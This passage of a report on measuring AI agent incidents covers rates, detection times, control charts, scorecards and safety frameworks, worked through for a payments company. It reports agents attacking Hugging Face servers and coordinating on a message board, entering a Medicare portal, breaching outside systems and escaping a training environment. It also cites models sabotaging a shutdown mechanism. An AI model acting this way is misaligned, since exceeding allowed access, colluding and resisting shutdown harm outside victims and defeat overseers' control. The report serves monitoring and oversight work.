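- Counted by action, it is 16 per 100 runs, almost twice as high.
- Counted by harm, it could be zero, if none of the 19 actions affected anyone outside the test.

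All three could be correct, so a headline that gives only "the incident rate" is of little use. The payments company should also not apply the 8% to its own agents, which would imply about 1,600 such runs among its 20,000 refund runs each month. Testers choose the tasks, tools and limits, often to see what an agent does when the permitted route is hard or closed, and most refunds don't put an agent in that position.

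ExploitGym gives an idea of how much the choice of tasks can matter. It has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. If an organisation doubled its share of unsolvable tasks, its rate of unauthorised actions could nearly double without any change in its agents. The payments company could track a similar figure, such as the share of runs in which a customer wants a refund for a payment that the agent can't find. If that share turned out to predict near misses, the company could use it as a leading indicator even when no near misses had occurred.

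OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. A run allowed more computing time therefore carried more risk than a shorter one, even though both count as one run.

The attack on Hugging Face itself has many possible counts:

| What is counted | Count |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 |
| Customer datasets that agents accessed | 5 |
| Hugging Face servers on which agents ran commands | 41 |
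| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Actions that Hugging Face reconstructed | About 17,600 |
| Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 |

Hugging Face's own account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, refers to a single agent. To the victim, hundreds of agents that share tools and credentials can look like one attacker. The number of actions is a poor guide to the damage, since Forlini reports that most of them failed. The number may better indicate how persistent the agents were.

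No one can calculate a meaningful risk per agent either. The 700 attackers would be between 0.7% and 3.5% of the tens of thousands of agents launched, but they did not decide independently. They read the same messages and used the same stolen credentials, so statistically the attack is much closer to one event than to 700.

### Other incidents in 2026

Few of the other public cases have a complete set of dates. A blank cell means the time is unknown or the available accounts don't establish it.

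| Incident | Onset | Discovery | Containment | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Meta agent exposed data | March | About two hours later | | | |
| Anthropic's models breached outside systems during tests | From April | | | | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | | 10 September | |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
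| OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment | September | About 15 minutes later | About 2.5 hours after discovery | | September |

Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems a week before OpenAI discovered it, so the usual formula would give OpenAI a time to containment of minus seven days. OpenAI took longer to contain the models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

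Srikumar and Nguyen report that an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before someone caught it. Two hours would be a good detection time for a slow fault, but when data is exposed, the number of people who can open it in that time matters more. Earlier near misses could have included times when an agent shared a file too widely but nobody opened it. A seeded test with a dummy file could have shown whether the permission system stopped such a change. It isn't clear from the two-hour figure alone whether Meta had recorded such near misses or run such a test, or whether anyone copied the data.

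Anthropic audited more than 140,000 hacking tests and found three cases of this kind, according to Lumenova AI (2026), which sells AI governance software. That is about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. Comparing this rate with OpenAI's 700 agents is unfair to OpenAI in one way, because all 700 were involved in a single attack. Anthropic's rate may also be too low, because the denominator should include only tests with a route to the internet. The others could not have harmed anyone outside. Counting the tests that could unexpectedly reach the internet would have provided a useful indicator beforehand, since it doesn't require an agent to do anything wrong. The earliest case was publicly disclosed 91 to 120 days after it happened, depending on its date in April, but that doesn't establish when Anthropic found it.

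**The Medicare portal.** OpenAI's agents entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August, 44 to 74 days later (the exact date isn't public), and told the government 84 days after the access. OpenAI was reviewing large numbers of past runs that summer. If the review uncovered the access, the delay depends mostly on when OpenAI started looking and is a poor measure of its everyday monitoring. Faster discovery might also have affected OpenAI's decision on 27 June that the ExploitGym test need not stop. News that agents had entered a government system might have made staff more cautious, even if the two incidents had different causes. Blocked attempts to reach outside sites could have given an earlier warning, and a test of the network limits could have shown whether they covered these runs. The dates don't show whether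 OpenAI had either kind of evidence.

**The training environment.** Detection took 11.5 days in July but happened within 15 minutes in September, a difference of about 1,100-fold. If detection times varied as much as the simulated outages described earlier, chance would rarely produce more than about a 32-fold difference between two events. New monitoring is a plausible explanation. However, the events were of different kinds, and the September case became public because OpenAI detected it. The comparison would leave out any escape that its monitors missed that month. Containment was still slow, at about two and a half hours.

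### Manifold's ledger and other public counts

Several organisations have tried to collect such cases. Manifold Security keeps a ledger of harmful agent actions that the operators did not intend. On 30 October 2026 it listed 59 publicly reported incidents, all from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

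The 70 days include the investigation, any repairs and the decision to publish, as well as the time it takes to detect a rogue agent. A company that discovers an incident in an hour and spends ten weeks repairing the flaw gets the same figure as one that discovers it after ten weeks and publishes the same day. The first company may have acted responsibly, because publishing the details of an open flaw can help attackers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's discovery took nine of the ten days between the attack and its announcement, while in the Meta case discovery took two hours.

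The ledger also leaves out undisclosed incidents, which probably differ from the disclosed ones. An incident with an outside victim is hard to conceal, but a company can repair a corrupted internal database without telling anyone. Large AI developers also attract more press attention than a payments company would. Right truncation also affects disclosure, because an incident that began on 1 September could appear in the October ledger only if someone disclosed it within 59 days, which is shorter than the median delay.

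Harff reports in *An AI agent leaked Instagram and Facebook user data* that Manifold sells software that monitors agents. Manifold therefore benefits if companies worry about slow disclosure, which is a reason to check its methods, though disclosure dates are fairly easy to verify. The causes are much harder to study. Only 24% of the incidents, or about 14, came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12%, or about seven, came with the exact model and version, which is far too few to compare one model with another.

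Other collections reach very different totals:

| Collection | What it counts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Harmful agent actions that the operator did not intend, July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent failures with no attacker, among 487 public events | 92 |
| Cyera, a data-security company | Damage by agents with no attacker, among 7,200 public AI incidents, September 2023 to May 2026 | 188 |
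| A review of public transcripts | "Rogue AI" incidents | 698 |

The Cyera figures come from a newsletter, *AI Agent Security Weekly Issue 19* (mrdecentralize, 2026). The last row comes from OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a secondary summary that also reports a fivefold rise in six months. Neither source is strong evidence. Even the two counts of failures without an attacker differ by a factor of two, which is unsurprising because the collections use different sources, periods and definitions.

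None of these totals comes with the number of agent runs over the same period, so the fivefold rise may only reflect wider use of agents. People may also have started posting more transcripts. The payments company can use the collections to learn which kinds of failure to look for, and could add any that are missing to its risk register. It can't use them to judge whether 12 near misses per 10,000 runs is high or low.

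The ledgers would be more useful if companies published the date they discovered each incident as well as the date it began, because readers could then tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

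## Setting targets, thresholds and responses

The payments company has to decide for itself whether 12 near misses per 10,000 refund runs is too many, based on what it can afford to lose and how much its figures normally vary. It also has to decide in advance what staff will do when a figure gets worse. With such a rule in place, OpenAI might have stopped its hacking test after the alert in June 2026.

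### Targets, thresholds and limits

A target is a level a company wants to reach, a threshold is one that triggers an investigation, and a limit is one at which an agent has to stop. For example, the payments company might aim to detect wrong refunds within 20 minutes by the end of the year, and investigate whenever detection takes more than 50 minutes. Its limit might be that agents can't issue refunds while the monitor is down.

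Confusing targets with limits leads to the wrong response. If agents stop whenever a figure misses its target, they will often stop for little reason, and staff will get used to overriding the stops. If managers treat a limit as a target, they will respond to a breach with an improvement plan while the agent keeps sending money.

Good results elsewhere shouldn't offset a breached limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard summary of the evidence about each agent. It includes pass-or-fail conditions called "floors". An agent that fails a safety floor doesn't get a profile, however good its average performance. Similarly, 20,000 correct refunds shouldn't offset an incident in which the agent pays every customer twice.

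OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, so the payments company should test its own stop on busy agents. Stopping an idle agent is little evidence that the stop would work on a busy one.

### A detection target from a tolerable loss

Suppose a fault makes an agent send 40 wrong instant refunds an hour, at $50 each. The company loses $2,000 an hour. If it will tolerate a loss of $2,000 from one fault, it has an hour between the first wrong refund and containment. If containment takes ten minutes, detection can take 50:

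time allowed for detection = tolerable loss ÷ (wrong refunds per hour × loss per refund) − time to containment

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Situation | Minutes allowed in all | Minutes left for detection |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 50 |
| Containment takes 38 minutes, as it did for the $400 refund | 60 | 22 |
| The bank recovers half of the money | 120 | 110 |
| Four agents share the fault | 15 | 5 |
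| Ten agents share the fault | 6 | None |

If ten agents share the fault, the loss reaches $2,000 before staff can contain it, even if they detect it immediately. The company then needs a limit in the payment system, such as a cap of $2,000 an hour on all instant refunds. The cap applies to correct refunds as well as wrong ones, so some customers will have to wait in busy hours.

Fifty minutes is also a maximum, so a company whose detection time averages 50 minutes will exceed its tolerance in many cases. It could instead require its monitor to detect 90% of such faults within 50 minutes. If it expects ten faults a year, it then accepts that about one a year will cost more than $2,000.

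An organisation that copies another's target skips this calculation. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* sets a response time of under an hour for critical incidents, including unauthorised financial transactions, and under four hours for problems such as a failed kill switch. At the payments company, a one-hour response would use up the whole allowance, leaving no time for detection. If the stop command failed during the refund fault, a four-hour response would cost $8,000.

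### Telling a signal from ordinary variation

The company can't derive a threshold for near misses in the same way, because a near miss causes no loss. It can instead use a control chart to check whether this month's rate is unusual compared with previous months. The American engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to help factories tell real changes in quality from ordinary variation.

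The chart shows each month's rate, a centre line at the long-run average, and a limit on each side. (These control limits only mark unusual results, and crossing one doesn't stop an agent.) If near misses follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the count equals the square root of its average. Charts usually place the limits three standard deviations from the centre:

control limits = average rate ± 3 × √(average rate ÷ exposure)

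If the average is 12 per 10,000 runs and a month has 20,000 runs, the exposure is 2 units of 10,000 runs and the limits are 12 ± 3 × √6, or 4.7 and 19.3 per 10,000 runs. The limits are closer together in a month with more runs.

| Month | Runs | Near misses | Rate per 10,000 runs | Control limits | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 20,000 | 24 | 12.0 | 4.7 to 19.3 | No |
| August | 30,000 | 45 | 15.0 | 6.0 to 18.0 | No |
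| September | 20,000 | 12 | 6.0 | 4.7 to 19.3 | No |
| October | 30,000 | 57 | 19.0 | 6.0 to 18.0 | Yes |

August had almost twice as many near misses as July, but most of the increase came from extra runs and the rest could easily be chance. October's rate is a signal, although the same rate in a month with 20,000 runs would not have been.

Limits this wide seldom raise a false alarm. With 20,000 runs a month and no change in risk, one would occur about once in 25 years. But the wide limits also cause the chart to miss real changes. A single month's figure would cross the upper limit only about a third of the time if the true rate rose by half, and about 92% of the time if it doubled.

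The chart also gives no signal for September, although chance alone would produce a month that low only about once in 15 years. The company could add closer limits at two standard deviations, which would be about 7 and 17 for a month of 20,000 runs. About one ordinary month in 20 would fall outside them, but if the true rate rose by half, each month would have about a 65% chance of exceeding the upper limit. These limits are sensible if an investigation takes a day or two. Staff should investigate low months too, since a fall may mean that the monitor has stopped working. Another common rule treats eight months in a row above the average as a signal, even if each is within the limits.

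The chart works badly for rare events. If the average is nine or fewer a month, the lower three-deviation limit is zero or below, so even a month without a near miss can't signal an improvement. Near misses involving wrong bank details average 3 per 10,000 runs, so the company can instead count the runs between one and the next. If the risk hadn't changed, only about one gap in 400 would last more than 20,000 runs.

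All these limits assume that events are independent and recorded consistently. The company should therefore plot distinct faults, and check for under-reporting before it treats a recorded fall as real.

### A scorecard for the payments company

The company can put its main indicators on one page, shown here with invented figures. The first half of the page explains what each indicator measures.

| Indicator | Definition | Exposure | Data source |
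|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss rate | Distinct near misses per 10,000 refund runs | 20,000 runs | Near-miss log |
| Capture rate | Share of near misses found in a search of agent logs that staff had already recorded | 40 near misses found | Monthly search by internal audit |
| Time to detection | Time within which the monitor detected 90% of the seeded faults it caught | 45 faults caught | Seeded tests |
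| Catch rate | Share of all seeded faults that the monitor caught | 50 faults planted | Seeded tests |
| Alerts | Number of alerts in the month | 20,000 runs | Monitor |
| Precision | Share of alerts that proved to be real problems | 180 alerts | Reviewers' decisions, with a sample checked again |
| Double payouts | Payout files that an agent submitted twice | 90 files in three months | Bank's records |

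The second half shows the latest result and who has to do what.

| Indicator | Latest figure and 95% interval | Owner | Threshold or limit | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss rate | 12 (8 to 18) | Head of refunds | Outside the closer control limits | Investigate within two working days, and give agents no new permissions until then |
| Capture rate | 80% (65% to 90%) | Internal audit | Below 60% | Mark the near-miss rate as unreliable and search more logs |
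| Time to detection | 40 minutes (depends on the slowest few cases) | Head of monitoring | Above 50 minutes | Find the cause of the delay, and lower the hourly cap on refunds |
| Catch rate | 90% (79% to 96%) | Internal audit | Below 80% | Have a person approve every refund until a new test succeeds |
| Alerts | 180 (exact count) | Head of monitoring | Above 250 | Add reviewers or merge duplicate alerts |
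| Precision | 17% (12% to 23%) | Head of monitoring | Below 10% | Revise the rules that raise the most false alarms |
| Double payouts | 0 (up to 3% of files) | Finance director | Limit: one | Suspend all payout agents |

The intervals matter when a figure is close to its threshold. The measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could be just below 80%, so the company should plant more faults before relying on the monitor for larger refunds.

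A figure's source also affects how much it deserves trust. Hsu and colleagues would label every entry in an agent's profile as measured, taken from the system's settings or a document, attested by its owner, or absent, with settings and documents labelled separately. If a policy says that an agent can only read records but its credentials let it change them, the profile has to show the conflict. The payments company could likewise label any figure that rests on a manager's word.

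### Goodhart's law and paired indicators

When people's pay or reputation depends on an indicator, they have a reason to improve the number by any available means. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The American bank Wells Fargo set its employees demanding targets for selling more products to existing customers. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised. The number of accounts per customer may once have been a fair sign of how much business people did with the bank, but under the targets it also reflected how many unauthorised accounts employees had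 opened. Managers would have had a better chance of noticing the problem if they had looked at the share of new accounts that customers used.

The scorecard pairs its indicators because a team can improve one by making another worse. Suppose the company promises the monitoring team a bonus for faster detection. The monitor currently catches 30 of the 50 seeded faults in ten minutes each and another 15, which need a more thorough check, in 40 minutes each. The average detection time is 20 minutes. If the team switches off the thorough check, the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, but the average detection time falls to ten minutes, so a board that saw only detection time would pay the bonus.

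Each pair exposes a different way of improving a number without improving safety:

- If staff record fewer near misses, the near-miss rate falls, but so does the capture rate.
- If engineers raise more alerts to look vigilant, precision falls.
- If engineers suppress every doubtful alert, the number of alerts falls and precision rises, so this pair looks better on both counts. Only the catch rate shows the damage.

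Measures of human approval also need to be paired with a second measure. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, an agent counts as needing a person's approval for every important action only if the approval log shows real scrutiny, with reviewers taking time over their decisions, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent belongs in a more autonomous class, whatever its settings. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal to see whether reviewers catch it. The payments company could report the share of these test proposals that reviewers refuse next to the share of changes that they approve.

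Pairing indicators doesn't help if the same team can distort both numbers, so internal audit owns the capture rate and the catch rate. A company can also abuse the owner column by naming one executive as the owner of every agent, which brings the share of agents with a named owner, one of the indicators in the hospital simulation, to 100%.

### What standards and guidance ask for

According to Barrett and colleagues, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations determine and document their risk tolerance, and choose measurements for the most significant risks first. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

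ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it or have promised to, for example in a contract. According to *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), the requirements include procedures for operational planning and continuous performance evaluation.

The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, extends the NIST framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) dates it to February 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), the profile recommends human checkpoints after an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software. It also recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses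 a threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort.

Sidhu and colleagues give the most detailed advice on indicators in their proposed guidelines. They say organisations should set targets for mean time to detection in proportion to the risk, and decide how to respond when they miss a target, for example with an external audit. Organisations should also set tolerances for false alarms and missed events. Rules for suppressing alerts should be open to audit and should never hide a severe alert or a new type of anomaly. Sidhu and colleagues accept slower detection for harms without a clear start.

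| Document | Status | What it asks for | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Documented risk tolerance, measurement, a way to switch systems off | Left to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for organisations that adopt it | Operational planning and continuous evaluation | Left to the organisation |
| Berkeley agentic profile | Voluntary | Checkpoints and shutdowns that thresholds trigger | Types of threshold; Stanford Law School's account mentions no set values |
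| Guidelines by Sidhu and colleagues | A research proposal | Detection targets, escalation, tolerances for errors, regular recalibration | Left to the organisation |

A company could therefore follow all four and still choose a detection target of a month. Some choice is reasonable because a refund agent and a hospital agent need different numbers. But outsiders can learn little about how strict a company's thresholds are from its claim to follow a standard. American banks have even less guidance because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, the model risk guidance their regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

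Stanford Law School's article criticises the Berkeley thresholds for acting too late, because an agent may have made its important decisions before it reaches a checkpoint. The article instead recommends human approval before any action above a set level of risk. For the payments company, a checkpoint after 50 calls would not stop an instant payout that takes one call. The article promotes its author's own list of controls, but the objection holds for any irreversible action.

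The article also objects that stopping one agent doesn't stop others to which it has passed tasks or access keys. The profile itself cites tests in which AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. If the payments company enforces its limit by cancelling the credentials that every agent needs to send money, it doesn't have to find each agent or rely on any agent to cooperate.

### Targets that software can read

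Thresholds in a policy document have no effect on an agent until someone builds them into its software. Mavračić proposes writing them in a file that both people and programs can read, called a Policy Card. The card lists what an agent may do, what it must refer to a person and what it must never do, along with the evidence it must record.

One of the examples is an agent that makes payments for a bank's customers:

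- The agent may send up to 2,000 to a payee the customer has paid before, if the identity check, risk score and other tests are satisfactory.
- It must refer a payment to a person if the risk score is 0.7 or higher, or if the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000.
- It must refuse if the customer has not passed the identity check or the payee is under sanctions.
- Over 30 days, no more than 1% of payment attempts should break the policy, and staff should handle 95% of referrals on time.
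- Certain events trigger an immediate review, however rare they are. They include a transfer to a party under sanctions and an override that two people have not approved.

This corresponds closely to targets, thresholds and limits. A program can compare two versions of the card to show exactly what changed. It can also check the card for errors, such as having the company delete a log before its next scheduled review.

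But the program can't check whether the numbers are sensible. With 20,000 payments a month, the 1% target would allow 200 violations. The rules can also have gaps. The ones Mavračić prints don't allow, refer or refuse a payment of 900 to a new payee that passes all the other checks. Those rules are only a selection, so another may cover this case, but a company should test its own card for such gaps.

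The examples show that a company can express its rules in this form, but not how often agents obey them. Mavračić expects agents to read their own cards and check their own compliance, but also describes separate gateways that enforce the rules. A gateway should enforce limits, because an agent that misreads $40 as $400 may also misread its card.

### Twelve AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers have the same problem with larger stakes. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks,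 analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

In this assessment, each key risk indicator (KRI) is paired with a key control indicator (KCI), which measures the safeguards. If the KRI crosses its threshold, the KCI has to reach a threshold too, or development should pause. The payments company can build such a pair from its earlier figures. Wrong bank details would cost $200,000 a year without controls, and the company tolerates $50,000, so its controls have to stop 75% of the loss. That requirement rises to 87.5% if agents make twice as many errors, and falls to 50% if they make half as many. The controls now stop 53%, which would just meet the lowest of these requirements.

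The developers' frameworks rarely contain numbers like these. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative KRI thresholds. OpenAI's framework has one of the few clear examples, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI would cross it if, for several months, a generation's worth of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Quantitative thresholds for safeguards are even rarer. No developer scored above 10% on quantitative KCI thresholds for preventing misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. Only two scored above zero on quantitative thresholds for protecting models from theft, including Google DeepMind, which scored 50% because it refers to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. No developer showed that its pairs of thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its stated tolerance.

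Scores for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and checks that they still work, ranged from 5% for xAI to 41% for Anthropic, with a median of 21%. A framework that combined the best existing approach to each criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a good deal by adopting one another's practices.

The scores are based on the companies' documents and may not reflect what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can earn a good score for stating a threshold even if the threshold is too high to help. Their organisation, SaferAI, also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third overall.

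Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, and Stelling and colleagues did not score the version released in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version drops a pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Revisions can also remove numbers. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out.

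### Legal deadlines

The reporting deadlines in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 can't serve as detection targets, because the reporting period starts only when a company learns of an incident. If the payments company took 15 days to notice 40 wrong refunds an hour at $50 each, it would lose $720,000 before that period started.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The EU deadlines concern high-risk systems, and an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on their type (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A company that uses agents only to issue refunds may fall outside both laws, though data-protection and payment rules could still require it to report an incident.

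Companies with these duties need an internal deadline for passing a possible case to their lawyers, probably the same day, and a record of when they first knew of it. They should also check the law before adopting a template. Microsoft's workflow, for example, cites Article 62 of the AI Act for serious incidents, but the duty is in Article 73 of the Act as adopted.

### When to start a new baseline

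A control chart compares this month with earlier months, which makes sense only if the agents and the way of counting have stayed much the same. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating alert thresholds regularly, for example monthly or quarterly, and after changes such as a model update. Hsu and colleagues propose that each agent's profile list the changes that cancel it and those that require a partial retest. A new type of high-stakes action, the loss of a critical control or a model change that could alter tested behaviour would ordinarily cancel the profile. A change of owner would ordinarily cancel it too, presumably because the new owner has not vouched for the agent.

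The payments company could use these rules:

| Change | Near-miss baseline | Seeded tests |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model, or new instructions for every agent | Start again | Repeat all |
| New tool or permission, such as instant payouts | Start a separate one for the new action | Add tests for that action |
| New monitor, or new settings | Start again, because the monitor finds most near misses | Repeat those for the monitor |
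| New definition of a near miss | Recount past events from their narratives, or start again | No change |
| More runs of the same kind | Keep | No change |

Agents that share a platform need particular care. Hsu and colleagues propose that a material change to the platform should cancel the profile of every agent built on it. They also mention a stricter option, in which each profile expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it. That would help when a supplier updates a model without the company noticing.

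A new baseline is uncertain at first. After one month it is based on about 24 near misses, with a standard error of 20%. After six months it is based on about 144, with a standard error of 8%. Until then, the company should keep the old limits as a provisional threshold, because it should investigate a new model that causes far more near misses than the old one. The company can learn faster by giving the new model a random tenth of the refunds while the old model handles the rest.

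Managers could also misuse a reset to hide a bad quarter. The company should allow resets only for changes on its list, record the reason before anyone sees the new figures, and leave the old line on the chart.
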